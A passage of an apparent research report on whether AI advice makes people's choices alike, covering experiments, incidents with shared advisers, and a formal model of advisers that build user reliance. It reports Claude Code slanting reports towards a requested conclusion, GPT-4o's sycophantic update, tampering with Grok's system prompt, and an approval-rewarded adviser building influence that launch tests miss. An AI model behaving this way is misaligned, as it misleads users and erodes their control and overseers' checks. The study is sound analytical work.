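Their own comparison of individual analyses shows that this conclusion is too favourable to Codex. They listed 174 possible decisions, such as which year's survey to use, and for each pair of analyses they divided the number of decisions found in both by the number found in at least one. The median was 0.70 for two Codex analyses, against about 0.45 for two human analyses or two by Claude Code. Codex did as many analyses as the human teams, but its analyses were more alike. The two AI systems' analyses also resembled each other (0.55) more than they resembled the humans' (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex).

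Both systems rarely included Eastern European countries, whereas a quarter of the human teams did. If most researchers came to rely on these systems, a result that held only in Western Europe could look as if many independent teams had confirmed it.

Alizadeh and colleagues also found an undesirable source of variety. When they told the systems to pick the results that best fitted the claim that immigration reduces support for social policies, Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of its reports that supported the claim rose from 10% to 90%. Often it had left out any rule for deciding what would count as support. Codex's reports changed much less. The experiment tested only one direction, but a user who hoped for the opposite result might well have got it from Claude Code. An audit that compared the two users' reports would then find disagreement, even though both rested on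 much the same estimates.

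## Experiments on whether AI advice makes people's choices alike

Audits examine only the AI's replies, so to find out whether advice makes people's choices alike, researchers have to randomly assign people to receive advice or not and compare the two groups' choices. The choices should have real consequences, because people may follow advice more casually when nothing is at stake. Researchers should measure how good each person's choice is as well as how much choices vary across people, because advice that halved the variety of pension plans people chose could be welcome if it mostly led them to avoid bad plans.

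Luettgau and colleagues found that 75% of people who discussed a problem with GPT-4o said they had followed its advice, but so did 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted with it about their hobbies. Discussing a problem therefore added about 16 percentage points to the share who said they had followed advice, and it brought no lasting gain in well-being over the hobby chats. The trial didn't measure whether people's choices became more alike.

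Variety is also harder to measure than an average. If choices roughly follow a bell curve, an experiment needs about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in the standard deviation of choices. Few of the experiments below have groups that large.

### When an AI agent makes the choice

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, studied AI agents that choose on a person's behalf. They used data from 1,000 American Facebook users, gathered between 2007 and 2012. For each user, they drew 50 pairs of pages the user followed and had GPT-4o pick one page from each pair. A generic agent had no information about the user, while a personalised agent had the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed and a 20-line summary of their status updates.

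The human baseline was a random pick from each pair, so it reflects the user's mix of tastes, not a decision between the two pages. Each agent had 50,000 pairs from the 1,000 users to decide, but the final analysis covers 42,003 of them because the agents sometimes failed to name one of the two pages. The abstract's figure of 110,000 choices seems to count the 110 pages needed from each user, not the agents' decisions.

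In a second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films from a list of 150, and did the same for books and podcasts. GPT-5-mini then picked the same number of items for each person. The personalised agent based its picks on a summary of the person's past ChatGPT messages.

The team measured distinctiveness between people by how unpopular the chosen items were. Eminem's page had 12,353 followers in the Facebook data and Edith Piaf's had 69, so a user whose agent picked Piaf scored as more distinctive. They measured diversity within a person in two ways. Topical diversity is the evenness of the choices across k categories, such as music and sport, where pᵢ is the share of choices in category i:

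−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ k

It runs from 0, when all the choices are in one category, to 1, when they are spread evenly across the categories. In the Facebook study, psychological diversity is how much the typical personality of a page's followers varies across the chosen pages. For the films, books and podcasts, the team instead measured how much the items' descriptions differed in meaning.

The table gives the agents' effects relative to the human baseline, in standard deviations.

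| | Facebook pages, generic agent | Facebook pages, personalised agent | Films, books and podcasts, generic agent | Films, books and podcasts, personalised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Topical diversity | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | about 0 |
| Psychological diversity | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Personalisation kept people's choices more distinct from each other but tended to narrow each person's range. Suppose Anna picks horror films 60% of the time and comedies 40%, while Ben does the reverse. If each picks one film, the two films belong to the same genre 48% of the time. A personalised agent that always picks each person's most likely genre gives Anna only horror films and Ben only comedies, so their genres never match. A generic agent doesn't distinguish between Anna and Ben, so it gives them much the same list, though that list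 may well contain both genres.

The abstract presents the second study as a replication, but one result changed direction. The personalised agent made people's choices slightly less distinctive on Facebook but considerably more distinctive for films, books and podcasts.

How people use an agent also affects how varied its choices are. When the personalised agent saw a person's earlier picks from the same list and chose all the new items at once, its choices were about as topically diverse as people's own. They were far less diverse when it chose one item at a time. Each new pick was added to the record the agent used to choose the next, so an early run of thrillers could lead to more. This loop can't be the whole explanation, because the generic agent, which had no such record, also became much less diverse when it chose one item at a time. An agent that picks a single film has no list to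 balance, and people who ask for something to watch tonight are probably closer to this case.

These results have two weaknesses as evidence about monoculture. First, Matz and colleagues scored distinctiveness by popularity, so if an agent gave a thousand people the same obscure film, all of them would score as highly distinctive. Second, nobody had to watch the films, so the results show what agents choose but not whether people would accept or enjoy those choices.

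The second study also tested people's own choices. The team randomly assigned participants to see all 150 items in random order, in ChatGPT's order for a general audience or in an order ChatGPT had tailored to them. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or diverse people's choices were. A ranked list is a weaker influence than a conversation, but this result suggests that an AI's preference for popular films affects variety much less when people still choose for themselves.

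### Aggressive and conservative pension advice

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured how much advice changed people's decisions. They recruited 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 whose workplace pensions leave the investment risk with them. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw a portfolio recommended by an AI, and could then revise their own. Participants received a real bonus of 500 to 30,000 won (up to about $20), based on a computer simulation of their final portfolio's growth until they turned 60.

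The experiment had a two-by-two design with 100 people in each group. Half the participants saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, with 60% of the money in high-risk products, and half saw a conservative one from GPT-4o, with 20%. Both models had worked from the same product information. Some participants in each half also read a short rationale. Participants knew that the advice came from an AI but not which model had produced it.

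To compare whole portfolios, Choi and colleagues placed each one on a line between the two recommendations. If A is the list of eleven weights in the aggressive portfolio, C the list in the conservative one and p a participant's own, the position is

(A − C)·(p − C) / |A − C|²

On a scale where 0 is the conservative recommendation and 1 is the aggressive one, the two groups' portfolios were 0.37 apart on average after the advice, allowing for where people started (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43). About 37% of the difference in advice therefore passed through to people's portfolios.

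| | Gap between the two recommendations (aggressive minus conservative) | Resulting gap between participants' final portfolios | Share passed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly return | 3.1 points | 1.2 points | 39% |
| Volatility | 6.3 points | 2.1 points | 34% |
| Money in high-risk products | 40 points | 13.7 points | 34% |
| Money in low-risk products | −20 points | −7.7 points | 39% |
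| Number of products held | −3 | −0.8 | 28% |

Adding a rationale to the advice had no clear effect. Four in five participants changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the advice, typically covering about half the distance. After seeing the advice, 27% believed their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, though this was true of only 3%. Those who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. Such overconfidence may therefore preserve some variety in people's choices.

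Choi and colleagues didn't report whether portfolios within each group became more alike. If everyone had moved 40% of the way to the same recommendation, the differences between their portfolios would have shrunk by 40%, but people moved by different amounts and made other changes of their own. No group revised without advice, so the experiment can't show how much people would have changed on a second look.

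It does show what could happen if a provider replaced one model with another for all its users. Suppose a million savers with $50,000 each consult a chatbot whose advice changes from the conservative portfolio to the aggressive one. If they respond as the Korean participants did, they will put about $6.9 billion more into high-risk products than under the old model. A quality check on individual answers might not catch this, because both portfolios are defensible. The aggressive one offers a higher return for more risk, and participants' return relative to risk didn't differ detectably between the groups. The change would become obvious in a crash, when those savers would lose more at the same time.

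The real shift would probably be smaller. Choi and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times and used its most common answer, which GPT-4 Turbo gave 32 times and GPT-4o only 16 times. Real users would have seen a wider range of portfolios. Many savers also leave a pension alone once they have set it up, so they wouldn't ask the new model. The experiment took place in spring 2024, and both models are now old. Its findings on how people respond to a recommendation will probably stay relevant longer than its findings on which model was more cautious.

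### Advice that didn't change donations

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that advice had no clear effect on a decision about donating money. Their preregistered experiment had 572 participants, of whom about 150 acted as advisers and 423 made decisions. Each decision-maker entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, they chatted with ChatGPT-5.5, chatted with another participant or got no advice.

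Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. Yet participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with their 47%.

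The AI's advice also changed with the setting. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 tries. In conversation it suggested £36.70 on average, with a standard deviation of £18.40, and the average suggestion from human advisers was almost the same. Testing the model only with the direct question would therefore have shown complete uniformity and missed the wide range of suggestions people received in conversation. The model seems to have adapted to what each person already wanted.

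Similar averages don't rule out a change in variety, because donations could bunch more closely around the same mean. The published confidence intervals are consistent with a standard deviation of about £24 in every group, which would mean that donations didn't bunch. But the intervals may have been calculated from a single estimate of spread pooled across all three groups, in which case they can't show whether variety differed between the groups.

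### Why the pension and donation results differ

The difference in tasks is a better explanation than small stakes, because both experiments offered modest sums of real money. Few people have a firm view on how to divide a pension among eleven products, but most have some idea of how generous they want to be. The amount participants planned to give before the chat accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in what they gave afterwards.

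The donation experiment was also too small to detect a moderate effect. It had a good chance of finding a difference of about £8 between AI advice and no advice, more than a quarter of the average donation. The results are compatible with anything from a £10 fall to a £1 rise.

The most important difference between the experiments may be the advice. The Korean participants saw one of two fixed portfolios that were far apart, so following the advice could make a large difference to their choices. The donation chatbot named an amount in only 64% of conversations, and its average suggestion was £6 above what people gave without advice. If those participants had followed it at the Korean rate of 37%, the average donation would have risen by about £1.50, far too little for the experiment to detect. So the two results don't conflict. Having the chatbot suggest £20 to half the participants and £70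 to the rest would show whether people resist advice about giving or whether the original participants had little reason to change.

### Better stories that resemble each other

The best-known evidence that AI help makes people's work more alike comes from short stories. Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from an AI and found that their stories were individually more creative but more similar to each other. The increase was small. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that stories by writers without AI scored about 90.0 for similarity, and that one AI idea raised the score by 0.87 points and five ideas raised it by 0.72.

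The same paper reports a modified replication with 97 stories, in which the ideas came from an AI playing varied personas. Stories were slightly less similar with AI ideas than without them, but not significantly so. The small sample could have missed a real effect, but the result differs from the original by more than chance would usually produce. The writers had a more varied adviser, so this isn't a failed replication. It suggests that the original stories converged partly because the AI's ideas were alike, not simply because the writers had AI help.

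Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, let people use a chatbot more freely. In one trial 200 people wrote short stories, and in another 400 people wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. Half could use GPT-5-mini. Separately, half could earn a bonus for originality and the other half for technical quality.

Nearly everyone with access to the chatbot asked it for a complete draft. These first drafts were very alike, and many of the stories began with the narrator waking up. People then rewrote the drafts heavily, which restored much, but not all, of the variety. On 19 of 28 comparisons of meaning and style, the final AI-assisted texts were still significantly more alike than texts people wrote alone.

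Paying for originality made AI-assisted pitches more varied on six of seven measures, although they remained more alike than unaided ones and their technical quality fell somewhat. Stories also mostly became more varied, but this could have been chance. These results partly support Hedden and Raghavan's expectation that competition restores variety. People offered the originality bonus still used the chatbot but copied less of its text. In the typical pitch, 67% of three-word sequences came from the AI under the originality bonus, compared with 87% under the quality bonus.

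*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) compared stories that only people wrote and revised with stories that only AI wrote and revised. Readers rated the human stories lower, but those stories were much less alike. Over two rounds of revision, the human stories lost some of their variety, while the AI stories became slightly more varied, mainly because their wording changed while their plots stayed the same. Some convergence therefore happens without AI, so experiments need a human comparison group at every stage.

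These writing results carry over to decisions only in part. A writer can paste in a chatbot's paragraph, but someone choosing a career has to fit the advice around their savings, family and qualifications. Measures of text similarity also pick up style, which has no counterpart in a decision to quit a job. And similarity among stories is a loss in itself, whereas pension plans may become similar just because people have stopped making the same mistake. How much of the AI's output people adopt does seem to matter for decisions too. In Jo and Raghavan's story trial, people who copied little from the chatbot wrote stories about as varied as those of people without AI. They chose how much to copy, so copying may not have caused the difference, but the result fits the finding that ChatGPT's ordering of films hardly affected choices people made for themselves.

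### Repeated reliance

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but a monoculture of advice would develop over years. *Tailored to you* followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Their reported willingness to take its advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session. By the end they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts.

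Comfort with asking people for advice fell in two of the three groups but held steady among participants whose chatbot worked from a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. The Google DeepMind team suggests that this chatbot felt more like a machine and so was less of a substitute for a person. Every group used AI, so the trial can't show how much comfort would have changed over five days without it. If people stop asking friends, they lose a source of advice that differs from one person to the next, and choices could converge even if uptake stays the same.

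Repeated advice can also weaken people's commitment to their plans without making those plans alike. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues in which people reflected on their careers over four days, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or in a written journal. Those who used the chatbot ended up less committed to their career plans. Lower commitment could lead them to explore many different careers or to all drift towards whichever one the chatbot favours, so it doesn't show whether their choices would become more alike.

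People may copy AI advice more or less as they gain experience with it. Jo and Raghavan found that people who had used AI more copied more of its text, but heavy users may differ from others in many ways. People might also become more sceptical after a chatbot gives them bad advice, though a five-day study gives them little time to discover that it was bad. In a longer trial, researchers could offer one group the same chatbot for a year, ask another group to manage without AI, and compare every few months how much savings, job moves and medical choices vary within each group. They would also need to record what happened after the chatbot's first serious mistake.

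## Cases in which a widely shared adviser or system failed

Few experiments last long enough for an adviser to fail badly, so most evidence on serious failures comes from real incidents. A shared adviser can stop working or give wrong advice, its operator can change it for everyone, or someone can tamper with it. These failures need different remedies. For example, a spare adviser helps when the usual one stops working, but people who don't know the usual one is wrong have no reason to consult the spare.

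The incidents below are on record because something went conspicuously wrong. They show that one fault can reach a huge number of people within hours, but not how often this happens, because nobody has counted the updates and working days that caused no trouble.

### When the adviser stops

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied US stock trading during eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. The outages occurred during trading hours and lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell significantly, though two articles from the team's university disagree about the size of the fall. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, puts it at roughly 10% of average volume, and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, at roughly 6%.

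Trading began to fall only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The fall was sharper for companies that had just released news. This doesn't show that the outages hurt anyone, since an investor who waits two hours to buy a share may lose nothing. Cheng told Lee that fears that an outage of one AI tool would shut down the market are unwarranted, because big institutions use several competing tools.

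Outages can also show what a shared adviser does while it is working. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026), a working paper, examined 21 ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024. It compared trading in 2,340 stocks during each five-minute interval of an outage with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. During outages, private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6%, and share prices moved together less. A single common factor explained 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market, compared with 17.0% at the matching times. The paper concludes that ChatGPT makes private investors' beliefs more alike, so mistakes that would otherwise cancel out become a risk to the whole market.

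The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. If ChatGPT pushed private investors to the same side of the market, their orders should have been more lopsided while it was working. The difference wasn't significant, although the balance between buying and selling did fluctuate less. The paper also argues that investors were overreacting together, but this rests on prices falling after heavy selling and then recovering within a few days. After heavy buying, prices didn't fall back, which looks more like trading on sound information.

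Cheng and colleagues saw some of the same changes during outages, including calmer prices, but interpreted them almost the opposite way. They think informed trading declined because ChatGPT normally helps investors get information into prices. Both papers could be right about different investors, because Cheng and colleagues found that trading fell more among institutions. Neither study had records of what investors asked or what ChatGPT replied. Cheng and colleagues also caution that the benefit appeared when relatively few traders used ChatGPT and might not last if everyone did.

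ChatGPT still breaks down occasionally. Asia Business Daily's *How Many Times This Year?* reported that a disruption on 11 May 2026 was the third that year.

A government order, not a technical fault, caused a much longer stoppage in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026; Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week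 government standoff*, 2026).

In its statement, Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That probably counts everyone who could have used the model, not everyone who had, because it had been out for only three days. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so most users lost their newest adviser but could fall back on an older one. An order covering every American developer would have been much harder to work around, because US organisations produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

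### When the adviser is wrong

A wrong answer is harder to notice than no answer. The clearest large example is the credit ratings given to mortgage securities before 2008. Investors around the world relied on three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, to judge how likely a bond was to default. Few investors could examine the thousands of home loans behind a mortgage security themselves, so they often accepted a triple-A rating, the safest grade, as enough evidence that it was safe.

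The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given triple-A ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The commission traced the downgrades partly to the agency's models, which gave little weight to the possibility of a sharp nationwide fall in house prices. The same assumption lay behind all the ratings, so investors who spread their money over many triple-A securities reduced their risk less than they thought.

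Having more than one agency gave investors little protection. A Senate investigation in the same year found that the agencies eventually downgraded to junk more than 90% of the triple-A ratings on subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 2007. An investor who compared two agencies' ratings would usually have found that they agreed. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with accurate language models, which tend to choose the same answer when they are wrong.

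The error lasted for years because a mistaken triple-A rating looks the same as a correct one until borrowers stop paying. The agencies began downgrading these securities in bulk in July 2007, when many mortgages were already in default. The downgrades did further damage because investors all learned at about the same time that their supposedly safe assets weren't safe. The Senate investigators thought that the mass downgrades, perhaps more than any other event, had triggered the crisis.

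The agencies differed from a chatbot in two important ways. The banks that sold the securities paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. Regulators had also written ratings into the rules on how much capital banks needed and what some funds could buy, so many investors couldn't ignore them. The commission split over what caused the crisis, though three of its four dissenting members also listed credit rating failures among the causes.

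### When the operator changes it for everyone

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally introduced a fault into ChatGPT for all its users. The company began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model, on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

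By Sunday OpenAI could tell from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first, with paying users due to follow later on Tuesday. The episode lasted about five days.

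ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If users asked for advice in a tenth to a fifth of their messages, a reasonable guess from the usage data, the faulty version probably answered hundreds of millions of such requests before Sunday night.

The fault came from how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, several signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

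OpenAI's tests before launch didn't catch the problem. None of the standard evaluations measured flattery, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went by the users' reaction and launched. A larger trial of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because people often like being flattered.

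OpenAI hadn't announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle. Users therefore had no reason to suspect that their adviser had changed between Wednesday and Friday. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates, and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. It wrote that it had a responsibility to adjust, with "so many people depending on a single system for guidance".

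OpenAI published no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice, so the amount of harm the update did is unknown. Any harm would not have shown up as uniform choices, because a flattering model endorses whatever each user already wants.

### When someone tampers with it

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that one user got such a reply after asking about a baseball player's salary.

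In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, Grok's operator, xAI, said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed xAI's review process. Newsday (2025) attributes it to an employee, but xAI didn't name anyone, disclose the wording or say how many people had seen the replies. The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, but xAI took more than a day to explain what had happened.

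People noticed quickly because the new instruction worked so badly that it put remarks about South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. If it had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, every reply would have been relevant and fluent, and the tampering could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

In February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that discussed Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). An xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt. After another unauthorized change led Grok to keep talking about "white genocide" in May, the company promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor replies around the clock.

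Grok failed again in July, when it called itself "MechaHitler" in its replies. A data ethics lecturer told NPR that changes to the chatbot appeared to have encouraged toxic content, and xAI removed a directive from Grok's instructions (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Reviewing employees' changes guards against tampering, but it can't prevent harm from a change that the company approves. Users usually have to rely on the operator to tell them whether a harmful change was tampering or approved.

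### How long the faults lasted

| Failure | People affected | How people noticed | Time until the fault ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT outages, 2023 | Anyone trying to use it at the time | It stopped answering | 18 minutes to 4 hours |
| Suspension of Fable 5, 2026 | All the model's users | Anthropic announced it | 19 days |
| Mortgage ratings before 2008 | Investors around the world | Borrowers defaulted | Years |
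| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Up to 500 million weekly users | Users complained and OpenAI monitored replies | About 5 days |
| Change to Grok's prompt, 2025 | Users of Grok on X, number not published | Replies were off the subject | A few hours |

Most of these faults ended within days. An operator that runs one central system can repair it for everyone about as fast as it broke it, as OpenAI did by going back to the earlier GPT-4o. But the speed may partly reflect which faults get noticed. An outage is easy to notice, and so is a chatbot that keeps bringing up South Africa. A chatbot with a slight, plausible bias would be more like the mortgage ratings, which looked sound for years, and the table can't include such a bias if no one has discovered it.

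Recovery may also take much longer than fixing the fault. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and it took ten days to get about 99% of the affected software running again. The crashed machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but the outage grounded flights and disrupted hospitals because airlines and hospitals used CrowdStrike heavily.

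CrowdStrike's software was a single point of failure, because a fault in it stopped the whole computer even though everything else worked. The outage is only an analogy for bad advice, since the computers installed the update automatically, whereas people can question or ignore a chatbot's recommendation. Bad advice can also seem good for years, while a crash is obvious at once. The closest parallel is the slow recovery. OpenAI could bring back the old GPT-4o within a day or so, but that wouldn't restore the job of anyone who had quit on the new version's advice.

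### Warnings about relying on a few models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the idea of a single point of failure to AI. Many applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields now depend on a small number of models, so a fault in one model can spread to every application that uses it. Models from different developers may also share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. When one model serves so many purposes, regulators and even its developer have difficulty keeping track of them all.

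The chatbot failures described here support only part of this warning. They show that one fault can reach all of a product's users, but not that it can disable hospitals, banks and schools together. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), noted that little research existed on how to predict or reduce single points of failure in AI.

In April 2025 the Bank of England said in *Financial Stability in Focus* that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and so misprice credit. This would resemble the mortgage ratings, with an AI model in place of the agencies. The Bank also thought that more advanced AI trading could make firms' actions increasingly correlated.

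That October the Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a case study of financial firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers, including how critical these suppliers are and how easily firms could replace them. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the board found dependence on suppliers and correlations between markets especially hard to monitor, partly because data are scarce. Regulators may therefore not know how many banks use the same model until it fails.

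The warnings became more urgent in 2026. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says the risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms plan to use more advanced AI. The committee asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank told Parliament in April it was using simulations to study "herding", in which AI agents all sell together and deepen a fall in prices. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a workshop on how shared technology could create common points of failure across firms.

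All these statements are about what could happen. None of them reports a market disruption that a shared AI model has already caused.

### Whether AI traders follow the herd

One of the few experiments on herding suggests the opposite. In a 2025 Federal Reserve study, Hansen and Lee repeated a classic experiment, first run on financial professionals, with language models as the traders. Each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. A trader who ignores the hint and copies the others joins an information cascade, in which a few early mistakes can mislead everyone who follows.

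*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the AI traders followed their own hints 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades accounted for 0% to 9% of the AI traders' decisions and roughly 20% of the humans'. Hansen and Lee also found that telling the models to maximise profit could make them herd, since copying other traders is sometimes rational.

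*Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of language models trading in simulated asset markets, found that the markets could behave in so many ways that it was hard to predict whether a price bubble would form. It also warns that models trying to maximise their earnings may make prices more volatile.

Hansen and Lee's result is reassuring about imitation, but a shared error is a greater danger when traders use the same model. In their experiment, each trader had a different hint, so relying on the hints kept their decisions varied. In a real market, thousands of investors might ask the same model about the same news item and get the same misreading. They would all sell without copying anyone, each believing they were acting on their own information. An AI trader that ignores other traders would not prevent this, because the error is already in the model's advice.

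## How an adviser gains power over the people who follow it

An adviser has power over people who act on its advice, even though they are free to ignore it. This is an obvious weakness in some proposals for making AI safe, which assume that a system can't do much harm if it can only answer questions, because nothing happens until a person chooses to act. Researchers call this approach "boxing", and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined it in 2012.

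Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that being able to ignore any single piece of advice doesn't make a long relationship with an adviser safe. He gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way alone. The driver still wants to reach the same places and was free to ignore the assistant on every trip.

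### When it pays to build reliance

In Oberman's model, a person and an adviser interact in rounds. In each round the person follows the advice with probability e, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This e is the influence coefficient, the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round it changes to

(1 − d)e + g(1 − e)

Here d is how fast reliance fades, and g is how strongly the latest message builds it. The value of g is zero for a plain answer and positive for a flattering message. The factor 1 − e makes reliance grow more slowly as it approaches its maximum.

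Suppose the developers reward the adviser for approval, such as thumbs-up ratings. Oberman assumes that people who already rely on an adviser question its answers less and rate them higher, so approval rises by a for each unit of e. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful than a plain answer, so it lowers approval by c in the current round but raises it in every later round.

In Oberman's main example, a is 1, c is 0.1, g is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade. Approval in each round counts for 95% as much as approval in the round before. If e starts at zero, a reliance-building message in the first round carries a penalty of 0.1 and adds 0.01 to approval in each later round. After discounting, these additions total 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds and 0.102 in a session of 16, so the message produces a net gain only if the session lasts at least 16 rounds.

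The change at 16 rounds is very small, because only one such message is worth sending and it raises e to 0.01. Influence becomes substantial only in much longer sessions. Oberman doesn't give the figures below for this example, but they follow from his equations.

| Rounds in the session | Reliance-building messages that pay | Influence coefficient at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.01 |
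| 50 | 27 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 54 | 0.42 |
| No limit | 64 | 0.47 |

Without a limit on the session, a message's discounted gain is 0.19 × (1 − e). This exceeds the 0.1 lost by sending it until e passes about 0.47, which takes 64 messages. The best policy then gives only plain answers, but by that point the person follows the adviser nearly half the time. If the adviser were more patient and valued approval in each round 99% as much as in the round before, building reliance would be worthwhile until e reached about 0.9. If that figure were below about 91%, building reliance would never be worthwhile.

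A safety test at launch could easily miss this, because e is then zero and no single message moves it by more than 0.01. Oberman proves that a tester cannot use the value of e at launch to put an upper limit on the eventual loss without also knowing how far into the future the adviser's reward extends.

Oberman is concerned with a loss of control, which can occur even if the advice is good. If an adviser always recommends what a person would have done anyway, the person's life goes exactly as before. But if e is 0.47 and the adviser changes its recommendations, nearly half of what the person does will change too. Oberman follows the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, whether or not anyone does. Someone who cares only about results would see no loss until the advice got worse, though even then it would matter who could make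 it worse.

### What caps and resets can do

Oberman analyses two safeguards. A cap keeps e below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. A reset returns e to a starting value after a set number of rounds.

A cap limits how much control the person can lose from then on. In the example, a cap of 0.1 means the person can count on following their own plan at least 90% of the time. The adviser still has a reason to build reliance up to the cap. Oberman's general guarantee is also weak for long relationships, because small influences can add up over many rounds. With a discount of 95%, it is useful only if the cap is below 0.05.

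A reset removes the incentive instead. If every session ends after 15 rounds and e returns to zero, building reliance is never worthwhile in the example. But a reset does little to stop an adviser that builds reliance for some other reason, such as an instruction from its operator. Such an adviser could still raise e to 0.13 within a session. A reset is also harder than Oberman's description of it as a memory wipe suggests, because deleting what a chatbot remembers about a user doesn't remove the user's habit of trusting it.

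Neither safeguard undoes what the adviser has already caused. Suppose a cap holds e at 0.05 and the adviser urges someone in every round to sell their house. After 14 rounds the person has probably sold it, and lowering e to zero won't get the house back. The safeguards also don't restore skills that people lose through disuse, such as the driver's ability to find the way. Both have drawbacks too, because a cap limits good advice as well as bad, and a reset loses the continuity that makes a long-term adviser useful.

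The model is deliberately simple. It covers one person and one adviser, and it leaves out changes in what the person wants. It also leaves out people who use advice to make a different plan, such as a driver who is told to take a detour, guesses that there is traffic ahead, and picks a third route. The numbers are illustrative, so they are not evidence about existing chatbots.

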